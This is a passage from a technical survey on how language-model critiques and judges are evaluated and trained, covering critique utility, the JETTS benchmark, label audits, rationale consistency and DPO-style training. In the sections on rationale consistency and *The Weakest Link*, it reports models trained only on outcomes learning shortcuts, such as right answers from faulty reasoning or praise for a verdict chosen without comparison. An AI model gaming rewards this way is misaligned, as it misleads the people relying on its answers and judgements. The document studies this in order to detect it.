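A model that receives a good critique may ignore it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in every role. In one arrangement, a reviewer passed its objections to a separate solver. In the other, three peers discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. The reviewer was more precise, with 86% of its warnings pointing to a real error, against 64% for the peers. But useful criticism changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time in the reviewer arrangement, compared with 93.5% in the peer discussion. It led to a repair 5.1% of the time with the reviewer and 28.6% with the peers.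 Outcome labels collected from the reviewer arrangement would therefore mark most of its sound critiques as failures.

Useful criticism changed even fewer answers, only 17.5%, when the solver was ordered to acknowledge each critique. Changing answers less often did have some benefit, because when the reviewer wrongly objected to a correct answer, the solver kept the answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the peers.

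Jiang and colleagues found similar resistance when the feedback was nearly ideal. GPT-4.1 mini had access to the correct answer, and to a full solution where one existed, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to ten rounds of feedback. OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the problems that remained unsolved. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback, depending on the dataset and on whether Claude used extended thinking. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may respond differently.

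The opposite error occurs when the actor succeeds without the critique's help. On a question with four options, an actor told only that its answer was wrong has a one-in-three chance of guessing the right one, so an empty critique could have a utility of 0.33. Stronger actors can often find the mistake themselves. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that in naturally occurring conversations, a large model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the user's feedback and 70% without it. A small model resolved it in 53% of cases with feedback and 26% without.

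A developer can check whether either critique helped by having the actor revise some solutions without any critique. This doesn't change which of the two critiques has the higher utility. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, ran this comparison with a very small critic, Qwen3-0.6B. On four tasks scored in percentages, its critiques raised the final score by 4.6 to 11.1 points on average compared with revision without a critique.

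An actor can also be too weak to use good advice. It might read critique A, miscalculate 20% of 40 as 4, and answer 44. In an experiment on speeding up computer programs, Yang, Harris and colleagues found that varying the size of the revising model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters changed the proportion of correct, faster programs by 50 percentage points, while varying the critic's size over the same range changed it by only 4 points. In some of their tests, a revising model that was too small made the first draft worse. Utilities measured with a small actor may therefore rank critiques by how easy they are to follow, and the order could change with a larger actor.

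Finally, a critique can reveal the answer, as critique D does. *DeepCritic* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often did this, solving the whole problem despite instructions to stop at the first error. Its critiques raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 74.0% to 80.0%, while those of the *DeepCritic* model raised it to 77.2%. The paper lists the higher result separately because it partly reflects the critic's own skill at mathematics.

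Researchers have several defences against leaked answers:

- Jiang and colleagues search the feedback for the correct answer and replace it with a mask.
- *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), which studies hints for mathematics problems, gives a model the correct answer and asks whether the hint states it or an equivalent expression.
- *RealCritic* (2025) uses a model to reject critiques that solve the problem first and criticise afterwards.

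Kim and colleagues address several of these problems at once with a judge that reads both the critique and the revision. The judge rates whether the critique is valid, whether the actor followed it, whether the targeted weakness improved, and whether the text still fits the original request, then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. This can reveal improvements that had nothing to do with the critique. But the standard again depends on a judge, so the method is more useful as a training signal than as an independent check on judge labels.

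### What JETTS measured

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how useful judges' own critiques are for revising answers. Its benchmark, JETTS, covers mathematics, code and instruction following. It includes ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all specially trained for evaluation, six of which can write critiques. In the refinement task, a model answers a question, the judge rates and criticises the answer, and the model may revise it up to nine times. The judge then picks the best version.

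The score compares the result with two simpler methods. One is the model's single most likely answer, known as the greedy answer. The other, reranking, has the judge choose among ten independently written answers without any critiques. The score is

$$\delta=\min\left(\frac{p_{\text{refined}}}{p_{\text{reranked}}},\ \frac{p_{\text{refined}}}{p_{\text{greedy}}}\right)$$

where each $p$ is the average performance of a method. A score above 1 means that refinement beat both alternatives.

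All the judges scored below 1. Themis 8B scored 0.996, two versions of Prometheus-2 scored 0.976 and 0.966, and SFR-Judge scored 0.941, 0.943 and 0.951 with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. Losses were largest in instruction following, at up to 10%.

Critiques can improve answers and still score below 1. If the greedy answers were 60% correct, the reranked ones 66% and the refined ones 63%, the critiques would have helped, but the score would be 63/66, or 0.95. Zhou and colleagues found that refinement could beat either the greedy or the reranked answers, but never clearly beat both on the same dataset. The results also show that choosing well and criticising well are different skills. SFR-Judge 70B closed 17% of the gap between the greedy answer and the best one available when it only had to choose among ten answers, yet its critiques scored 0.951.

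Zhou and colleagues then read more than 100 refinements and found two main failures. Judges gave high scores to answers with real mistakes because of their style, such as being easy to follow, so the feedback didn't prompt the model to correct the mistakes. In the tank problem, a judge would be making this error if it praised a clearly written answer of 50. Judges also criticized minor points of style in fully correct answers, which led to pointless revisions and sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. For example, a judge might criticize the layout of a correct answer of 48, and the model might then introduce an error when rewriting it.

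*CompassJudger-2* (2025) later reported a more favourable result. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters used critiques to revise their answers to chat requests. Critiques from CompassJudger-2-7B raised the average scores of all three, by 1.0 to 3.1 points out of 100. Critiques from RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B, a judge of the same size, raised one model's average by 0.2 points and lowered the others by 1.7 and 2.2. The benchmarks reward answers that a grader prefers, so these scores are weaker evidence of correctness than results on the mathematics and code tasks in JETTS. But they show that judges of equal size can write critiques of very different value.

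### How to audit a set of labels

JETTS tests judges as critics, while a developer with thousands of judge labels needs to know whether those particular choices were right. A random sample is enough for a useful estimate if the developer has reference answers:

1. **Repeat each label in both orders.** Show the judge the same two critiques again, then swap them. Count how often its choice changes when the order does, and how often it changes when the order stays the same.
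2. **Write new refinements.** Have the intended actor write eight with each critique, and eight with no critique. Set aside critiques that state the answer.
3. **Compare the labels with the outcomes.** Where the two critiques produced different numbers of correct refinements, check whether the judge chose the one with more.
4. **Try a trivial rule.** Score the rule "choose the longer critique" on the same pairs.
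5. **Read some of the critiques.** Have people who know the subject check the claims.

The refinements must be new because the old ones may have determined which critiques entered the set. The reflections in ReflectEvo's judge pairs, for example, had all succeeded once. If a reflection's true utility is 0.2, counting that success along with seven new attempts would give an estimate of 0.30 on average.

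If a model does the reading in step 5, the developer should first check its labels against human ones. Jiang and colleagues had two people label 50 errors from each task and found that o4-mini's labels matched theirs 96% of the time, while GPT-4.1 mini's matched only 78%.

Suppose the developer wants 200 decided pairs. If every pair resembled the example with utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, about 14% would tie, so the developer would need to start with about 233 pairs. That takes 3,728 refinements with critiques and 1,864 without. If the judge's label then matches the outcome in 130 of the 200 decided pairs, the agreement rate is 65%.

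Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the critique shown first has the better outcome in half the pairs, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.65 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.30. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found higher kappas, between 0.85 and 0.915, when they had other models re-mark the mathematics answers in their study, but marking a final answer against a known one is a much easier task.

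Correcting for chance agreement matters more when a judge assesses critiques one at a time and most are sound. If 90% are sound and the judge approves 90% at random, its labels would be correct 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.17.

The sample size also limits the precision of the result. The standard error for 65% of 200 pairs is $\sqrt{0.65\times0.35/200}$, or 3.4 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 58% to 72%. If the developer had started with 200 pairs and written only one refinement per critique, 48% of the pairs in the same example would have tied. The remaining 104 pairs would give an interval from 56% to 74%, and the ceiling would also have been lower.

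The length rule is a harder baseline to beat than chance. Suppose it matches the outcome in 116 pairs, or 58%, which puts the judge 7 points ahead. That difference comes entirely from the pairs where the judge and the rule choose differently. If there are 60 such pairs, with the judge right in 37 and the rule right in 23, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 14.5 points. Because the interval includes zero, the audit would not have established that the judge does better than the length rule.

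A good score for the length rule doesn't prove that the labels are bad, because longer critiques may contain more useful detail. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains critics of generated web pages. With one critic, the average score of the refined pages rose from 38.5 for its shortest critiques to 54.0 for its longest. Critics trained in other ways showed a weaker or uneven pattern. Nobody assigned the lengths at random, so these results don't show that the extra words caused the improvement. To test whether the labels favor length itself or useful detail, a developer can repeat the audit on pairs of similar length. This needs a larger sample, because halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many pairs, or 800 instead of 200.

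## How well do judges tell a sound critique from a flawed one?

An audit against refinements shows whether a judge picks critiques that help the actor, but not whether it can recognise a true critique. The most direct way to test this is to give the judge critiques that people have already checked.

Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They drew 49 random items from HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons between pairs of chatbot responses. Each item has a request, two responses, a human critique and a critique by a model. The researchers read each model's critique and labelled it correct if it accurately identified problems in the responses. Three models then tried to predict these labels by two methods:

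- In the direct method, the model reads the request, the responses and the critique, and decides whether the critique is correct.
- In the matching method, the model also receives the human critique. It extracts the core points from both critiques, leaving out minor complaints, and measures how far the two sets of points overlap.

| Judge | Direct method | 95% interval | Matching method | 95% interval |
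|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 60–84% | 45 of 49 (92%) | 81–97% |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 24 of 49 (49%) | 36–63% | 42 of 49 (86%) | 73–93% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 13 of 49 (27%) | 16–40% | 36 of 49 (73%) | 60–84% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat guessing at the direct question, but the intervals are wide, and its true accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 84%. GPT-5 mini did no better than guessing. GPT-4o mini's whole interval lies below 50%, so it must have made the same kind of mistake repeatedly, and reversing all its answers would have given 73% accuracy. A model could score this badly by approving almost everything in a set where most of the critiques are flawed. The share of flawed critiques matters for Gemini's score too. If 36 of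 the 49 were flawed, a judge that rejected every critique would also score 73%.

Gemini's two intervals overlap slightly, but both methods were tested on the same 49 critiques, so the comparison is more precise than the intervals suggest. Matching got nine more right than the direct method. In the least favourable case, it corrected all 13 of the direct method's errors and made four new ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 just under 5% of the time. The gains were larger for the two smaller models.

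The tank problem shows why matching is easier. To reject critique B directly, a judge has to check the actor's calculation of the loss. A judge given a human critique that attributes the error to the second 20% only has to notice that B attributes it to something else. Matching is mostly reading comprehension, because a person has already done the reasoning. The experiment therefore tests the effect of giving the judge more information as much as it tests the method of judging.

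For training, Wang, Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini with the matching method. It was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro answering directly and cost about an eighth as much per token. They measure overlap by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's points that also appear in the human critique) and recall (the share of the human's points that the model found). If a model makes four core points and two of them are among a person's three, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. A critique counts as sound if its F1 score is above 0.5. Gemini had its best result, 46 of 49, when overlap was measured by recall over all points, including minor ones. But when the researchers rewarded a model for recall, it learned to write far too many criticisms.

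Few developers have human critiques to match against. When GPT-4o labelled the ReflectEvo pairs, it was given the correct answer but not the location of the error, so its task was closer to the direct method.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

Judges are usually scored on their verdicts, because verdicts are easy to check. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested how well a correct verdict indicates sound reasoning. Several models compared pairs of responses from HelpSteer3's validation set, wrote a critique of each pair and named the better response. A program checked each choice against the human preference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critique with the human-written one.

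In the test, flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those made by RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge. In one of the paper's examples, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge rates both as factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human annotator also prefers the first, but because the second wrongly blames the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness.

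A judge choosing between two critiques would be right half the time by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on competition mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely, and found that correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning.

The percentages are approximate because the matching with human critiques is fallible. If Gemini's matching was wrong 8% of the time, as in the test of 49, and equally often for sound and flawed critiques, the corrected figures would be about 21% for Gemini and 30% for Claude. Matching can also penalise a critique for a valid objection that the human annotator didn't think of, and Gemini was grading some of its own critiques.

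Wrong verdicts, by contrast, almost always came with flawed critiques, so a wrong verdict is a good reason to reject a critique. But a correct verdict is only weak evidence that the critique is sound. This supports the order of steps in UnifiedReward-Flex, which checks the verdicts first and the reasoning second. The second step is useful if a fifth or more of the evaluations that reach it are unsound.

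### Rationale consistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, developed a more detailed measure of whether a judge has the right reasons. They work mainly at Alibaba's Qwen team, and they call the measure rationale consistency. It also uses HelpSteer3, and the calculation has four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the human annotators' explanation for each preference into single points. It keeps concrete complaints about the responses and discards vague remarks and duplicates. The researchers kept 1,000 examples with three to seven points each, 4.37 on average.
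2. The judge under test lists its reasons in order of importance and then chooses a response. Every judge gives the same number of reasons, such as five.
3. A second model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, scores how fully each reason covers each human point, from 0 for a missing or vague match to 1 for a complete one.
4. A program pairs reasons with points so that the total score is as high as possible. Each reason can count towards only one point, and each point can use only one reason.

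The result is

$$\text{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|},\qquad S=\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score for human point $i$ and judge's reason $j$, $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing, $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human points in example $k$, and $N$ is the number of examples. Without the one-to-one rule, a judge could write that a response "breaks the instructions" and collect credit for three different violations.

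In one example, a user wants short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and a message about playing in advance. The human annotators preferred the second of two responses and made four points: the first omits the game's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, while the second omits the message about playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, both from 2025, also preferred the second response. The larger model, o3, scored 0.75 for making three of the four points. It checked the lengths and noticed the first response's missing name and the second's missing message. The smaller o3-mini scored 0. It praised the second response for its emoji, its labels and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but it didn't check their length.

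Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models released over roughly the previous year, and the best reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3 and o3-mini agreed with human preferences about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern. A developer who picked a cheap judge for the accuracy of its verdicts could therefore get one that rarely identifies what is wrong.

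The score is a form of recall, so 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of a judge's reasons are false. It ignores extra reasons, true or false, including real flaws that the annotators missed. A judge limited to five reasons can't cover all the points in an example that has six or seven. The human points can also come from three annotators together, each of whom would probably have missed some of them alone. The differences between models are more informative than the absolute scores, and they seem stable. When DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of the Qwen model, the scores were almost identical ($R^2$ = 0.983). The ranking of models also stayed similar on 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

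Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. A Qwen3 model's consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 after training that rewarded only correct choices, but rose to 0.37 when the training also rewarded matching reasons. The verdict-only version had learned to pick a winner and then praise it, and the share of its reasons that did so without comparing the two responses rose from 18% to 62%. The extra reward also improved the verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% with it and 75.7% without it.

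### Earlier tests of GPT-4

Researchers were already using GPT-4 to grade critiques in 2023, often without knowing how well it did so. The developers of Shepherd, a critic model from that year, had GPT-4 compare its critiques with those of other models. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists 352 critiques in Shepherd's test set and cites the Shepherd paper itself as evidence that GPT-4 was unreliable in this role.

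*The Critique of Critique* broke the task into smaller questions. Its method, MetaCritique, splits a critique into short statements and measures precision, the share of those statements that are true, and recall, the share of the statements in a reference critique that the critique covers. For the tank problem, suppose critique B makes three statements: the tank starts with 50 litres, the solution has a clear layout, and the loss is miscalculated. Two of the three are true, so B's precision is 0.67. But B misses the reference critique's only point, that the second 20% applies to 40 litres, so its recall is 0. Precision alone would give B credit for safe statements without penalizing it for missing that point. Critique A scores 1 on both measures.

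*CRITICEVAL* instead gave the judge a reference critique and asked for a single score. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two specialised 13-billion-parameter models wrote critiques for nine kinds of task, including translation, summaries, mathematics and code. Three human experts rated the critiques, and several models then tried to reproduce the ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations, where 1 means two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

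| Judge | With a reference critique | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The average human scored 0.79. All four models are now old, but the gap between GPT-4-turbo's scores with and without a reference is still informative, because it was about as large as the gap between its score with a reference and a hypothetical 0.85.

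A correlation is hard to relate to preference labels, but it can be converted. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the probability that a judge and the human raters put two randomly chosen critiques in the same order is

$$P=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. For GPT-4-turbo this gives 74% with a reference critique and 66% without, and for the average human 80%. Two critiques that one critic writes about the same solution are usually closer in quality than two random ones, so agreement on a typical preference pair would probably be lower.

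Critiques of mathematics and code were easier to grade than critiques on the other tasks, although they were harder to write. Averaged over all the models in the study, the correlation between the models' grades and human ratings was 0.23 on the four mathematics and code tasks and 0.03 on the other five. Critiques of reasoning contain claims that a judge can check, whereas the quality of a comment on a translation is more a matter of opinion.

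The experts also sorted the critiques' faults, and the most common were failing to mention an error and giving poor or no suggestions for fixing it. A judge that only checks whether a critique's statements are true will overlook omissions, and MultiCritique's seven categories don't cover them either.

Higher-rated critiques led to better revisions. When InternLM2-20B-Chat revised answers in mathematics and code, 7% of the revised answers passed with critiques by Llama2-70B-Chat, 10% with its own critiques and 51% with the human-edited reference critiques. But GPT-4 had seen the correct answers when it drafted the reference critiques, so some of the increase from 10% to 51% may come from critiques that revealed the answer.

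*MM-CRITIC* (2025) later applied the same design to models that handle images, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and the reference critique fixed at a score of 8. It also found that references made judging more reliable, though GPT-4.1 still tended to give longer critiques higher scores.

### How far people agree about critiques

Human ratings are the standard in all these tests, so disagreement between people limits how well any judge can score. In *CRITICEVAL*, the average human correlation was 0.79 for critiques of a single response, 0.77 for critiques comparing two responses, and 0.87 for corrected responses. It was highest for corrections probably because a rater can compare them with a known good answer. GPT-4-turbo, when given references, reached 0.70 on the comparisons and 0.82 on the corrections.

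People can also agree on which critique they prefer without establishing which one is correct. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, human reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. This figure doesn't measure how often the preferred critique was correct, since a reviewer who can't find the bug may be swayed by a confident description of one that doesn't exist.

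In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) left less room for opinion by asking narrower questions. They collected critiques of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The agents handled customer-service requests in a simulated shop or wrote data-analysis code. Judges stated whether each step contained an error and explained why. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then sorted the critiques into three groups: right about both the error and the reason, right that the step was wrong but poorly explained, and wrong to report an error at all. On a first batch that all three labelled, their agreement was 0.78 by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

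| Judge (all 2025 models) | Critiques | Error and reason right | Error right, reason poor | No error at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

These percentages pool the counts for both kinds of task. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, about 65%, for the strongest judge. That is close to the 64% for the best single combination in the counts, which is how often Qwen3 was fully right when it examined the customer-service work of an agent running on the same model.

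When gpt-oss-120b with high effort found a real error, its explanation was poor in 112 of 362 cases, or 31%. Qwen3's explanation was poor in 68 of 216 cases, also 31%. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet likewise misdescribed roughly a third of the problems it correctly detected, although the tasks and the method of checking were different.

The annotators reviewed only the errors that judges reported, so *Counsel* can't show how many errors the judges missed. It can compare judges that examined the same steps. With high effort, gpt-oss-120b produced 250 fully correct critiques and Qwen3 produced 148, so Qwen3 found far fewer real errors despite its slightly better percentage. The annotators also had the advantage of seeing how each task ended, while the judge saw only the steps up to the point it was judging.

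The judges in *Counsel* wrote critiques rather than choosing between them. A model that misdescribes a third of the errors it finds might still recognise a correct description from another source. But if it first forms a wrong explanation of its own, it may prefer a critique that matches that explanation.

### Comparing solutions that are all correct

In ReflectEvo, GPT-4o chose between two reflections that had both led to the right answer. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a similar task in *The Weakest Link*, but with solutions instead of critiques. They were training small models to reason like larger ones and wanted to catch solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

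In one question, four 45-inch remoras are attached to a 300-foot whale, and the task is to find their combined length as a percentage of the whale's. The remoras measure 15 feet in total, so the answer is 5%. A model rewarded only for correct final answers added the remoras' length to the whale's, divided 15 by 315 to get 4.76%, and rounded it to 5%. A check of the final answer alone accepts this solution. The judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from early 2025, compared it with a sound solution and correctly identified the false step.

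Zimmer and colleagues used the judge in two ways. In the first, it checked one solution at a time for any error in the reasoning. The model in the whale example, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 76.2% of its final answers right on school mathematics, but only 64.4% of its solutions both reached the right answer and passed the audit. About 16% of its correct answers therefore failed the audit, and on competition mathematics 21% did. Both rates are much higher than the very low one that Wang, Wang and colleagues found in mathematics. A large range of possible answers makes lucky guesses unlikely, but it apparently gives less protection against the shortcuts a small model learns when it is rewarded only for its answers.

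In the second use, the judge chose the better of two solutions that had both reached the right answer. It compared each pair in both orders, and a solution won only if the judge chose it both times. On competition mathematics, solutions from the model trained only on answers won 25.5% of their comparisons, while solutions from the researchers' own method, which penalises any solution that strays too far from what the larger model would write, won 56.2%.

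A person checked 60 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all of them. The true agreement rate is probably at least 94%, by Wilson's formula. This is by far the best result for any judge in this section, but it applies only to the first use, judging whether a single solution contains an error. The paper also cites this check as support for the pairwise choices, but it includes no human check of those choices.

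Choosing between two correct solutions is a different task from finding an error in a solution. An accurate auditor should choose well when only one solution contains a false step, but when both are sound, it must choose on other grounds. The instructions for the pairwise comparison list clarity and structure, rigour and the correctness of steps, the quality of the explanation, and completeness as criteria. A judge could follow them faithfully and prefer a solution mainly because it was better presented.

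The person who did the checking didn't know which training method had produced each solution, but Zimmer and colleagues don't describe hiding the judge's verdict, and someone who knows the verdict may be more inclined to agree with it. In early trials, the judge rejected unusual but valid shortcuts too often and sometimes let small arithmetic slips pass. The researchers tried to correct both faults by changing the instructions. A judge with these faults would favour critiques that wrongly object to a shortcut and mark down critiques that correctly report a slip.

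### From single critiques to pairs

None of these 2026 tests gives a judge two critiques of the same solution and checks its choice against a human finding of which one is true. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey from January 2026, says that selecting reliable judgments from several models' evaluations is underexplored. Tests of newer judges on pairs of critiques are also hard to find. The newest judges scored in this section, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, date from late 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

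The results for single critiques still give a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose one critique in a pair is sound and the other flawed, and a judge assesses each separately with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 73% accuracy. If its errors are independent and equally common for both kinds of critique, there are three possible results:

- It is right about both critiques in 53% of pairs and chooses the sound one.
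- It is wrong about both in 7% and chooses the flawed one.
- It gives both the same verdict in the remaining 39%, which leaves it with no basis for a choice.

If the developer forces a choice and the judge picks at random in the tied pairs, 73% of the labels will be right. If the developer drops the tied pairs, which make up more than a third of the data, 88% of the remaining labels will be right. A judge that reads both critiques together might do better, since it can check the points where they contradict each other.

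## Does training on judge labels improve answers as much as training on outcomes?

A critic can be useful even if the judge mislabeled a quarter of its training pairs, so the practical test is whether its critiques lead to right answers. In the few experiments that compare the two kinds of training, critics trained on outcomes have usually done better on this test than critics trained on judge labels. The advantage ranges from nothing to about ten percentage points, and no experiment has changed only the labels.

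### Outcome pairs against GPT-4o's pairs

Li and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They trained each of their three small models once on ReflectEvo's outcome pairs and once on pairs labelled by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using DPO with similar settings. Each source of questions had its own training data and its own test of 500 questions. In each test, the model answers a question, a program marks the answer, and the model reflects on and revises only the answers marked wrong, so revision can't lower the score.

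The table gives the percentage of right answers after revision. In the "retry" column, the untrained model simply tried again without writing a reflection.

| Model | Questions | First answer | Retry | Untrained reflections | Outcome pairs | GPT-4o's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | LogiQA | 30.2 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 41.8 | 39.2 |
| | MATH | 14.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 15.2 | 14.8 |
| | MBPP | 28.4 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
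| | BIG-bench | 38.2 | 52.4 | 51.0 | 63.0 | 59.6 |
| Mistral-7B | LogiQA | 28.8 | 31.2 | 34.2 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| | MBPP | 20.4 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 23.2 | 22.6 |
| | BIG-bench | 36.6 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 50.2 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | LogiQA | 47.6 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| | MATH | 34.6 | 40.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| | MBPP | 54.4 | 59.2 | 59.6 | 58.6 | 59.4 |
| | BIG-bench | 61.2 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 75.0 |

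Outcome pairs gave higher scores than GPT-4o's pairs on all seven tests of Llama and Mistral, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. Mistral has no MATH result because Li and colleagues discarded its MATH reflections as too poor to use. With Gemma, the two kinds of pairs tied on one test, and GPT-4o's pairs gave higher scores on the other three, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. But Gemma gained nothing from outcome pairs that it couldn't get by retrying, so its results are weak evidence about which labels are better.

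These differences are small for tests of 500 questions. A score of 41.8% has a standard error of 2.2 points. Comparing two critics on the same questions is more precise, but even the largest gap, on BIG-bench with Llama, is only 17 questions. Llama got 309 of the 500 wrong at first, and repaired 124 of them after training on outcome pairs and 107 after training on GPT-4o's pairs. If the two sets of repairs overlapped only by chance, the critics would have different results on about 145 questions, and a lead of 17 would be 1.4 standard errors. That lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the critics differed on 75 questions or fewer. Over all eleven tests, outcome pairs are ahead by 50 questions in 5,500, or 0.9 points.

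Outcome pairs still led to higher scores than judge pairs in two variations of the LogiQA experiment. When Mistral learned from reflections that Llama-3.1-8B had written, it scored 39.4% with outcome pairs and 38.6% with judge pairs. When Llama-3-8B had to identify its own wrong answers, it scored 40.6% with outcome pairs and 37.8% with judge pairs.

Even a reliable gap would be hard to attribute to the labels, because the two training sets differ in other ways. The outcome sets were 1.8 to 2.5 times as large as the judge sets. GPT-4o also compared only reflections that had already led to a right answer, so its pairs contain no failed reflection for the critic to learn to avoid. In effect, the experiment compares an outcome check alone with an outcome check followed by a judge's choice. Li and colleagues report no run with the outcome sets cut to the size of the judge sets to remove the difference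 in size. They also report no run with GPT-4o's pairs labelled at random, which would have shown whether its choices taught the critic anything.

The trained model writes both the reflection and the revised answer, so training on reflections may also have changed how it revises. In that case, some of the gain doesn't come from better critiques. The retry column helps check this. On LogiQA, Llama trained on GPT-4o's pairs beat an untrained retry by only 0.4 points, or two questions.

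Li and colleagues also used the outcome check without preference pairs, fine-tuning the models to imitate reflections that had worked and the right answers that followed. Llama then reached 71.2% on BIG-bench and 23.6% on MATH, well above either kind of preference training. But a version that taught reflecting and revising in separate stages got only 45.4% on BIG-bench, below the score from a retry. Because the imitation data included right answers, these results also don't separate better critiques from better revising.

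### A stronger model as author instead of judge

GPT-4o can write reflections as well as choose between them. On LogiQA, Li and colleagues repeated the training of Llama-3-8B with reflections written by GPT-4o:

| Training | Llama's own reflections | GPT-4o's reflections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 46.2% |
| DPO on outcome pairs | 41.8% | 48.8% |
| DPO on GPT-4o's pairs | 39.2% | 48.0% |
| Imitation in one stage | 43.8% | 52.0% |
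| Imitation in two stages | 49.4% | 41.2% |

With either kind of pair, using reflections written by GPT-4o instead of Llama raised the score by 7.0 to 8.8 points, while changing the source of the labels moved it by 0.8 to 2.6. However, most of GPT-4o's advantage was there before any training, and DPO added less to its reflections than to Llama's own. The two-stage result reverses the order. The table suggests that a developer already paying for GPT-4o may gain more by having it write critiques than by having it compare them, though a written reflection costs far more than a two-word verdict.

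### Judging the refinement instead of the critique

Yu and colleagues found a much larger gap with RCO, their method of training critics on the utility of their critiques. They collected 8,000 solutions from four Llama models on dialogue, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code. Each critic wrote four critiques per solution, and the model that wrote the solution revised it five times with each critique. Each critique's reward was its utility, calculated as described earlier by averaging ten verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 2024 model.

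RCO starts from the same theory as DPO, in which the ideal critic's log-ratio equals the critique's score divided by $\beta$, minus $\log Z$. DPO never measures the scores and gets rid of $Z$ by subtracting one critique from another. RCO puts the measured utility $U$ in place of the unknown score and estimates $Z$ from the four critiques:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_i\mid x)}+\log Z(x)-\frac{U(c_i)}{\beta}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad Z(x)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{U(c_i)/\beta}$$

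Here $N$ is 4 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss is zero when each critique's probability has changed by exactly the amount its utility implies.

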